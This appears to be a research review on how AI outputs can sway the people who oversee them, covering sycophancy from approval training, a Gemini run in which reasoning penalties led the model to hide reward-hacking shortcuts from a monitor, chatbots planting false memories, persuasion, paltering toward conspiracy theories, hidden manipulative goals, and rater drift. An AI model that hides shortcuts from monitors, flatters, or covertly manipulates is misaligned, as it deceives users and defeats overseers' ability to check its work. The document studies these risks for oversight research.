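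The OpenAI case is good evidence that training on approval can produce a sycophantic model in a real product and that normal checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up reward.

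Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The first change gives more weight to human judgment, so the testers' independence from the model matters more.

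### When training penalizes what a monitor reads

Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn how it reached a result. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the reliability of that reasoning was doubtful even though training had never scored it. When they let a trained model reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. Google has since described what can happen when training does score the reasoning.

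*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them in its reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

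Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the penalty made it stop mentioning them in the other run. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because a model may discover more shortcuts during training whether or not anyone penalizes its reasoning.

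The run was small and was not part of training any production model. The penalty was also automatic, so the case does not show a model learning to mislead a person. But people and automated monitors read the same kind of reasoning after a model is released. The reasoning failed to mention about one shortcut in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. A monitor reading only the reasoning could have missed these shortcuts, though one that also inspected the solutions might still have caught some. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

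## Can a conversation with an AI change what people remember and believe?

By the time an overseer reaches the end of a 3,000-line log, nearly all of it is off the screen, and the verdict depends partly on what the overseer remembers. Memory is easy to distort. Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, and a colleague showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates differed depending on whether the question used "hit" or "collided." Loftus has since worked with researchers at MIT to test whether a chatbot can distort memory more than a written question does.

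### False memories of a robbery

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people from Prolific a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop, which they could not pause. After a short game of Pac-Man, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, five of which contained a false detail. One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car," although the robbers had arrived on foot.

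Fifty people answered on a written form. Another fifty typed their answers to a chatbot that followed a script and didn't comment on them. The last fifty talked to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to respond to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to reinforce the false details, so it told people who accepted one that their answer was in line with the evidence, and told people who rejected one that their answer didn't fit the evidence or what most people had said.

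Everyone then took a memory test, including a control group of fifty who had not answered any questions beforehand. Nearly all the participants took it again a week later.

| What people did before the test | False answers at once | False answers after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Answered a written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Answered a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
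| Answered a chatbot that gave feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five critical answers, not of people. In the first test, people who got feedback gave an average of 1.8 false answers out of five, compared with 0.5 in the control group. The scripted chatbot did not mislead people significantly more than the written survey, so typing to a chatbot seems to make little difference in itself. Feedback raised the share of false answers by almost ten percentage points, but the groups were small and the difference between the two chatbots was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04).

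The security camera question shows how confirming a person's answer can reinforce an error in the question. A person who answers yes has agreed only that there was a camera, and may barely have noticed the mention of a car. In one conversation, the chatbot replied that the answer was correct, repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car, added that the camera had probably filmed it, and praised the person's attention to detail. The person had now read about the car twice, the second time as an apparent finding of the investigation that their own answer seemed to have helped establish.

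Doubting a false detail didn't always keep people from remembering it later. None of the robbers had a tattoo, and one participant told the chatbot they weren't sure any did. The chatbot replied that this answer didn't match its records, but that the tattoo was easy to miss and few people had noticed it. In the memory test, the participant reported seeing a tattoo. Loftus said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality* that "when you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them."

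A week later, the feedback group's rate of false answers had hardly changed, which Chan and colleagues take as a sign that memories planted by a chatbot may be more stable. But the other groups' rates had risen, so the gap between the feedback group and the control group shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, and the gap between the feedback group and the survey group halved. The control group's rate nearly doubled, perhaps because the first memory test mentioned the false details, for example in a question about whether people had seen a robber with a tattoo.

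The researchers also report that the feedback group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group. They scored confidence in each false memory as 1, 2 or 3. The control group averaged 0.48, which is possible only if people without false memories counted as zero. The feedback group's higher average therefore partly reflects its larger number of false memories, so it is weaker evidence that people held each one more firmly.

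The experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show that a chatbot distorts memory more than a person who gives the same feedback. The chatbot was also following instructions to mislead. A sycophantic model would confirm people's mistakes without being instructed to, but it would probably not dispute their correct answers.

A follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), tested a subtler method. The researchers had 180 people read an article, then slipped false details into a summary of it or into a chatbot's conversation about it. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading conversation increased them significantly more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested recall only immediately, and that people had no personal interest in the article and no other source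 to compare it with. A rater who judges an answer about an unfamiliar passage would often also lack a personal interest in it and another source.

AI can also give people false memories without a conversation. In another experiment summarized by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or AI-altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from altered images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again.

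### How AI out-argued expert persuaders

Political opinions usually can't be scored as right or wrong, so experiments on persuasion measure how much people change their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants recruited through Prolific. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers told the models to persuade people by giving them information, and did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

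The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people than a chat about a non-political topic did.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
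| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI models | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

All of the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, and the best could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI models' average.

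The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI, see how much each of their past conversations had shifted someone's view, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. They trailed the AI models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after.

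The models normally replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of less than two points.

The limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how understood they felt fell by only about seven. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a human or an AI no longer made a clear difference. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how much it can say in the time available.

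The experiment can't separate the effects of speed and length because it limited both at once. The chat platform also slowed the humans, who could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. For a rater, length probably matters more than speed, since the answer is usually finished before the rater sees it. A developer could ask models for shorter answers, but that would remove only part of the effect, because the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as a coached elite debater.

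In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to persuade participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers also gave participants from the fourth experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations. They could no longer detect any effect of the AI or the canvassers on how much people donated.

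### Knowing that it is an AI

Overseers, unlike those participants, know that they are dealing with an AI. Tomaino's participants argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI. Tomaino thinks they changed their minds more because they argued less, since people who argue have to come up with reasons for what they already believe, and those reasons strengthen the belief.

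The AI label mattered less when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, or asked them to try to persuade it. The label also gave the model no advantage when people read a message they couldn't answer.

These exceptions suggest that the label affects some overseers more than others. A rater who reads a finished answer has no chance to argue with it, so knowing that an AI wrote it should make little difference. A red-teamer talks to the model at length but is trying to make it do something, which resembles the goal that made participants argue more. A monitor who asks a model to explain its own actions may be the most exposed, because they are having a conversation but may see no point in arguing.

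### Lies, selective facts and corrections

Persuasive AI would be less of a problem for oversight if models were much more persuasive when they were right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using 3,996 US adults from an online survey marketplace. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75.

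A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. In three of the four experiments, the researchers told the models that they could invent evidence. In the other, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
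|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the models were free to lie, those arguing against conspiracy theories did not consistently change people's beliefs more, on average, than those arguing for them. But arguing against the theories did produce more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

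When the researchers told a fifth model, GPT-5.2, to promote a theory, it usually argued against it or refused, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three recent models mostly followed them.

The accuracy instruction reduced the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two-thirds and left the effect of arguing against it about the same. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't. Often it began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But when it did argue for the theory, the effect was 64% as large as it had been without the instruction.

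It did this mostly by selecting true statements and leaving out the context that would have changed their meaning. This is paltering, one of the four kinds of misleading language in *Machine Bullshit*. Costello and colleagues identify it as a possible threat to human oversight, because someone who checks the claims one by one may find nothing to correct. The Belphins answer also used real quotations to support a false conclusion.

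Immediate correction worked well. After the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the experiment. The researchers did not survey them again later, so it is unclear whether the original change or the correction would have lasted. A developer could use the same method with a rater, but only after finding out that the model had misled them.

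People also tended to rate the misleading AI more highly. In the first experiment, they gave its arguments an average of 4.1 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.8 for the AI that argued against the theories. They found it more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose more. Training a model on these ratings would have rewarded it for promoting conspiracy theories.

The higher ratings may reflect sycophancy more than skillful deception, because the participants had chosen theories they half believed, and an AI that argued for those theories was partly agreeing with them. The pattern may also not be general. Costello and colleagues pooled conversations in which the model had followed its instructions from all four experiments, and they reported higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theories.

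People were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the share of people who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, depending on the model. Raters may show some of the same caution because an employer may check their verdicts. A rater might privately find a dubious answer convincing and still hesitate to approve it.

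### Covert goals

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's use of manipulative language is a poor predictor of its effects on people, so looking for such language is not a reliable way for developers to catch a manipulative model. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 crowd workers in the UK, the US and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, steering savings into one of two investment funds, or promoting one of two invented food supplements.

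For some participants, they also told the model to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI, so comparing the groups shows what the conversation added to slanted information.

In the policy experiments, an automated judge found manipulative techniques in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them and 8.8% when it was not. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two.

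In the finance experiments, telling the model to manipulate people helped it strengthen views they already leaned towards, but did not significantly help it reverse their views. The health results were weaker and more mixed. The model reversed more preferences than the cards did when it was told to manipulate, but was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences when it was not. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on nearly every measure, so a test on raters in one country may not predict how raters elsewhere will respond. Akbulut and colleagues measured every outcome in the same session as the conversation.

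Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied everyday advice in *The Hidden Puppet Master* by having 1,035 Prolific participants in the US and UK choose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person depend on it or selling them something. In others it had a hidden aim of helping the person, or no hidden aim.

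Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. People also rarely put a slider back in exactly the same place, so the 16 points do not measure how well the hidden aims worked. Participants gave the second rating right after the conversation, and the researchers did not follow up later.

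Shen and colleagues scored every conversation in the study with existing automated methods for detecting manipulation, deception or unethical persuasion. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, predicted how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was just 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46.

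An automated monitor that screens for manipulative wording could therefore miss the conversations that change people most. It could still be useful, because Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails. But to find out whether a model changes its raters' judgments, a developer would need to measure the raters, for example by recording their verdicts before and after they read the model's answers.

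### From survey participants to overseers

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people, mislead them or pursue a hidden aim. The experiments therefore measured what models can do when instructed, and the effects are probably larger than those of a model that is answering a question. Training on approval might lead a model to behave this way without any instruction, but none of these experiments tested that.

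Most participants were lay people, and nobody was paying them to judge the topics. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour whatever they concluded. Raters may have instructions, sources and accuracy bonuses, which should help them. But a financial stake did not fully protect participants in Akbulut and colleagues' finance experiments. They could invest a small bonus in the strategy they had chosen, and more of them did so after talking to the AI than after reading the cards. These participants had no correct answer to look up, so the result is weaker evidence about raters who do.

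Knowing the issue and having experience with AI probably help people resist AI persuasion somewhat. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users were harder to sway, but people who trusted AI more were easier to sway. Raters use AI constantly, but these results don't show whether the job also makes them trust it more.

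The effect on verdicts also depends on the rater's initial confidence. Suppose raters accept an answer whenever they think it is more likely right than wrong, and a persuasive argument raises their confidence in a wrong answer by 12 points. The argument makes 12% of raters switch to accepting the answer if their initial confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 24% if it is spread evenly from 25 to 75, as it might be on a hard question. Costello and colleagues studied only people in that uncertain range, so their results apply best to the difficult items that developers still pay people to judge.

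Unlike the witnesses to the robbery, a monitor who talks to a model about what it did can reread the relevant lines of the log before reaching a verdict. This takes time, and the monitor has to either suspect that their memory is wrong or make a habit of checking. The participant who came to remember a tattoo presumably didn't suspect that the memory was wrong.

For influence to last, the change must carry over to other outputs, and the conspiracy experiments provide slight evidence that it can. People who heard the case for one theory also came to believe somewhat more in theories the conversation had not covered, and people who heard the case against one came to believe less in the others. This result was exploratory and was measured minutes after a single conversation, whereas a rater may read dozens of AI answers in a shift.

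## Do people who judge AI outputs for months begin to judge differently?

Nobody seems to have published a study that follows AI raters for months and measures whether their standards change. Such a study would need to record who gave each verdict, when, and what they had already read. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Elena Kopteva and Vitaliy Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the datasets outsiders can analyze often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. These datasets also usually lack any record of what a rater saw earlier. Data vendors presumably have better records.

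People's judgments of AI outputs are inconsistent even over a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. They repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called the answer much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Three days is too short for a job to change anyone's standards, so these reversals are ordinary inconsistency, which would make a slow change in standards hard to detect.

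The nearest evidence comes from people in similar jobs and from short experiments.

### Claims that moderators have seen before

Content moderators decide which posts an online platform should remove, so they read many false claims. Some former moderators told The Verge in 2019 that the job had gradually made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust, or doubt that 9/11 was a terrorist attack. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested one possible cause, the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

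Their first experiment involved 199 moderators at the outsourcing company TaskUs, mostly in India and the Philippines, who took part during a work shift. All had been at the company for at least three months. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and filled in questionnaires. They then rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

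The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The paper's 7.1% figure is the relative increase from this 3.2-point gap. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false headlines about equally. It added 0.10 points to a headline's accuracy rating, while being true added 0.66, so truth affected the moderators' ratings much more than familiarity did. The effect of repetition was about as large as in surveys of the general public in the same two countries, which suggests that the job gave the moderators little protection against it.

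In a second field experiment, with 239 other moderators, Lin and colleagues varied what participants rated when they first saw the headlines. Some rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how interesting they were. Among those who rated interest, repetition made false headlines seem 0.09 points more accurate. Rating accuracy at the start reduced this effect by 0.15 points, enough to eliminate it. The estimate of this reduction is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28 points, but the surveys of the public, which had 2,181 participants, gave the same result.

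A general warning seems to help people less than judging each claim does. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* compared experiments that warned participants in advance that some statements might be false with experiments that didn't. The illusory truth effect was 0.34 standard deviations with a warning and 0.44 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

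The moderators had seen each repeated headline only once before, earlier in the same session, so the experiment can't show what months of exposure do. Lin and colleagues do cite earlier work in which the effect grew with each repetition. Raters also seldom see the same sentence twice, but a model may repeat a false claim in many answers. Raters who check facts are already doing what protected the moderators. Those who judge tone, or choose the answer they would rather receive, are doing something closer to rating headlines for interest, and they might absorb false claims.

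### When annotators see the AI's answer first

To save time, some projects show annotators (people who label data) an AI's suggested label and ask them to accept or correct it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this practice with 410 annotators. Most of them tagged quotations from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines, choosing from a list of themes such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people tagged each quotation.

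When annotators saw no suggestions, only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested were chosen by a majority. When they saw the suggestions, 81% to 87% were, depending on how the screen presented them. All five annotators agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and on up to 38% when they did. Someone who judged quality by agreement among annotators would have thought the labels had improved.

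The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the annotators' majority verdicts, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the verdicts of unaided annotators and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen its suggestions. Some of the changed verdicts may have been improvements, because the task was subjective and an annotator can overlook a theme. But verdicts influenced by GPT-4 can't serve as an independent test of it.

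In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, so each check had a right answer. The researchers had written the figures but told participants that they came from an AI. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half.

Seeing three good or bad examples first made no clear difference to how well people checked the other seven, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behavior. A chance at a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% didn't help either. When annotators had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, they rejected fewer wrong figures, which suggests that raters who have to justify each rejection may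 approve more errors.

People's attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation. Those with more favorable views accepted more wrong figures, while the sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. This is only a correlation, but if months of work made raters fonder of AI, they might begin to miss more of its mistakes. If they mostly saw it fail, they might become too strict.

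The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used the remedy described earlier, recording their own label for each item before seeing the model's. They labeled more than 10,000 items this way, but the model's label for one item could still affect how they judged the next.

### Learning an AI's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people carry an AI's bias over to new items. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

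The network exaggerated the human labelers' small shared bias because their labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias towards "more sad," it reproduced the bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it called every set sad.

Another 50 people first judged 150 sets alone and called 49.9% of them sad. They then judged 300 more. For each one, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Their initial answers rose from 50.7% sad in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so answering before they saw the network's answer did not keep them from becoming more biased over time.

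Participants who saw other people's answers, which were much less biased than the AI's, did not become more biased. Both the AI's answers and the AI label contributed to the change. When the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, the share of participants' answers that were "more sad" reached only 55.3% in the last block. When they presented people's answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%.

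In another task, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average, and over 30 trials people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. In a longer follow-up they rose by 5 points, still only a fifth of the algorithm's bias. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Months of reading good answers might therefore make raters better at their job.

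Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. A developer who asks raters whether a model has changed their judgment may therefore get an unreliable answer.

In these experiments, the AI was still giving answers when the researchers measured the change. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested people after the AI's help had ended. Participants first classified images in an imaginary medical test with help from a biased AI. When they then classified more images alone, they continued to make the same errors as the AI.

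*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested ways to protect people from an AI's errors in three experiments with 616 participants. People judged 60 invented tissue samples with an AI's help and 25 without it, using a simple rule about whether most of the cells were dark or light. Telling them that the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But in the last experiment, people who had the AI's help made more errors than people who worked alone throughout, even when they had been warned.

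All of these changes appeared within a single experiment, on simple images. Participants also saw the AI's answer to each question after giving their own, which resembles a teacher's correction, whereas a rater usually sees only the output and no verdict on it. The closest case from real work is a study by Kwong and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, in which clinicians began to make decisions differently after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. It was a case study, so other changes could also explain the shift.

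### Strain that many raters share

Raters' judgments could also change without the model persuading them of anything. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful work may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort, validate feelings unconditionally and delay practical advice.

This is a hypothesis, and they don't claim to have found the effect in any model's training data. Reports of low pay, insecure contracts, high quotas and repeated exposure to violent material come mostly from content moderation and safety labeling. Strain might still affect preference ratings if the same workers move between moderating violent material and rating answers, or if the prompts they rate involve abuse, self-harm or violence.

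Suppose strained raters give 20% of the verdicts, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer. Overall preference for that answer then rises by 3 percentage points, for example from 50% to 53%, however many raters the developer hires. The reward model would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than the alternative. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, ideal training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. The 20% and 15-point figures are invented, because nobody has measured either quantity.

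Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If raters work in groups of $n$ and verdicts within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of independent raters is the actual number divided by:

$$1 + (n-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters are equivalent to about 48 independent ones. The correlation would make the 3-point shift harder to detect without making it larger.

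Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. One is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation should increase with exposure to the material, which only someone with the vendor's records could test. The others concern the trained models:

- The comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and almost absent on neutral questions.
- Models trained with different workforces should differ most on those emotional prompts.
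- Affected models should spend more of their replies to distressed users on validation and less on redirecting them.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models should lean towards emotional support over standard refusals.

Outsiders could test these four predictions on public models. But a company that deliberately trained its model to comfort people could produce similar results, so records of individual raters would be a better test. If raters' verdicts stayed stable over time, after adjusting for topic, model version and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis. Even if all five predictions came true, they would be evidence about working conditions, not about persuasion by a model.

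The mix of items can also change verdicts. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two experienced researchers marked uses of "rather than" in computer science papers as annoying or legitimate. The researchers kept some older papers in the second batch because a category's share of a sample can affect how readily people apply it. As a model improves and bad answers become rarer, raters might therefore start to reject answers with milder faults.

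Familiarity with AI writing could also make raters stricter. Raters in preference datasets tended to favor answers containing "rather than" and similar contrasts, but the two researchers found about one in ten uses in 2026 papers annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that raters who compare single answers reward such a phrase without seeing how tiresome it becomes over a longer text. A long-serving rater who has seen it hundreds of times might begin to mark it down.

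### A red-teamer and LaMDA

The best-known red-teamer to reach an unexpected conclusion is Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization. In the fall of 2021, he began testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots. According to the Washington Post's *The Google engineer who thinks the company’s AI has come to life*, he had signed up to check whether it used discriminatory or hateful language.

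Google engineer Blake Lemoine asked the company's AI model LaMDA about religion as part of his work, and continued those conversations out of personal interest. In Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), Lemoine recalled that LaMDA "told me it had a soul." He came to believe that it might, and published transcripts to support the view that it was sentient. In Newsweek's *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend the Machine*, he described talking to LaMDA for "hundreds of hours" and said it was a friend, whatever science concluded about its nature. Google put him on leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules, and later fired him.

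The conversations may have changed what Lemoine believed, but his earlier beliefs may also explain his conclusion. He was a Christian mystic priest as well as an engineer, and asked who could "tell God where souls can be put." There was no published record of what he had thought about machine consciousness before the assignment. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. This suggests that LaMDA did not affect everyone the same way, but most of the others may have had shorter conversations about other subjects. The public heard about Lemoine because of his conclusion, so his case can't show how often testers change their minds.

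It is also not clear that Lemoine became worse at the assigned task. Fortune (2022) reported after the dismissal that Lemoine still wanted people to know that LaMDA held discriminatory views about some races and religions. Lemoine continued to report the kind of fault the assignment was about, although a tester who considers a model a friend might report fewer of its faults.

More recent chat logs, which didn't come from testing, show models making claims like LaMDA's in long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 users who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and much more often in longer conversations. The claims might have kept people talking, or long conversations might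 have produced the claims. Because the study selected people who reported harm, it can't show how often this happens to ordinary users or red-teamers.

A developer could study the question directly by recording red-teamers' beliefs before they start, then randomly assigning them to either one long project with a single model or several short projects with different models. All of them would judge the same saved transcripts before and after their projects. A difference between the groups' judgments afterward would be evidence of how prolonged contact with one model affects judgment, because random assignment should make the groups' earlier beliefs similar on average.

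### Telling a changed rater from a changed model

If approval of wrong answers rises over a year, the raters may have become easier to mislead, the new model's errors may be more convincing, or both. A developer can separate these explanations by having fresh and long-serving raters judge wrong answers from an old model and a new one. Suppose their false approval rates are:

| Raters | Old model | New model |
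|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 20% | 30% |
| Long-serving | 26% | 41% |

Long-serving raters accept 6 percentage points more of the old model's wrong answers than fresh raters do. Fresh raters accept 10 points more of the new model's wrong answers than of the old model's. If these two effects added up, long-serving raters would accept 36% of the new model's wrong answers, but they accept 41%. The extra 5 points are called the interaction. The developer would expect an interaction if the new model had learned to exploit a weakness that raters develop on the job.

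With 400 items in each cell, the rater effect and the model effect each have a standard error of about 3 points. The model effect is clear, and the rater effect is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The interaction combines four uncertain percentages, so its standard error is about 4.5 points, and an interaction of 5 points could easily be due to chance. The developer would need about 2,500 items in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction of that size.

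These calculations assume that every verdict is independent. If ten raters judge 40 items each and verdicts from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the formula for groups divides the sample size by nearly 3. The standard error of the rater effect then rises to about 5 points, and the 6-point difference is no longer distinguishable from chance either. Spreading the items across more raters would help more than giving the same ten people extra items.

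Even if long-serving raters judge more leniently than new ones, months of judging AI outputs may not be the cause. The raters who stayed may have been more lenient from the start. To check, a developer could randomly assign new recruits to rate either AI-written or human-written answers for several months, with the same hours, pay and instructions. If only those rating AI answers began to accept more wrong answers on a common test, the AI text would be the likely cause. If both groups changed equally, the likely cause would be the rating job itself. Including right answers in the test would show whether raters had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more lenient.

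Rotating raters to other work would limit their exposure to AI outputs, but it wouldn't show why their judgments had changed. If their false approval rate fell after a break, they might have recovered from fatigue, or an AI's influence might have faded, as most of the persuasion from single conversations did. Rotation also takes experienced raters off the work, and their replacements may develop the same problem if working conditions caused it.

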